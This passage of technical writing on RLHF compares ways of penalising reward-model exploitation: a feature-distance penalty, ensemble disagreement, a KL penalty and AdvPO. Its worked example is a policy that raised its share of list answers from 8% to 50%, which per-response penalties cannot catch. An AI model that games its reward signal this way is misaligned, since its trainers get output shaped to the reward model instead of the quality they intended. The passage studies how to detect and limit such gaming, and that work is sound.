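Another approach measures how unusual a response is, rather than whether reward models agree on it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares a response's features inside the reward model with those of responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The penalty increases with the distance between them, relative to how much the features normally vary. This penalty can be large even if every reward model agrees, so it could discourage summaries far longer than any in the data.

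The uncertainty penalty would not have stopped the policy from overusing lists. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were lists, so a single list is an ordinary answer. The policy was unusual because it gave lists half the time, and no penalty based on one response at a time can detect that. The KL penalty does compare whole policies, but it would have had little effect. Raising the share of lists from 8% to 50%, with no other change, produces a KL divergence of only about 0.6, which lowers the reward by about 0.03 points at the coefficient of 0.05 used in that run. AdvPO's penalty on the policy's average embedding is better suited to the problem, provided that the embedding records whether an answer is a list.

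Closeness to the training data doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as Medina and Janet point out about the distance measures that chemists use. A reward model can be wrong about familiar responses if the annotators were wrong about them. Distance and disagreement can also move in opposite directions. In the three runs by Sahoo and colleagues, disagreement was highest for the policies whose responses were closest to the reward models' training data. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to record both distance and disagreement.
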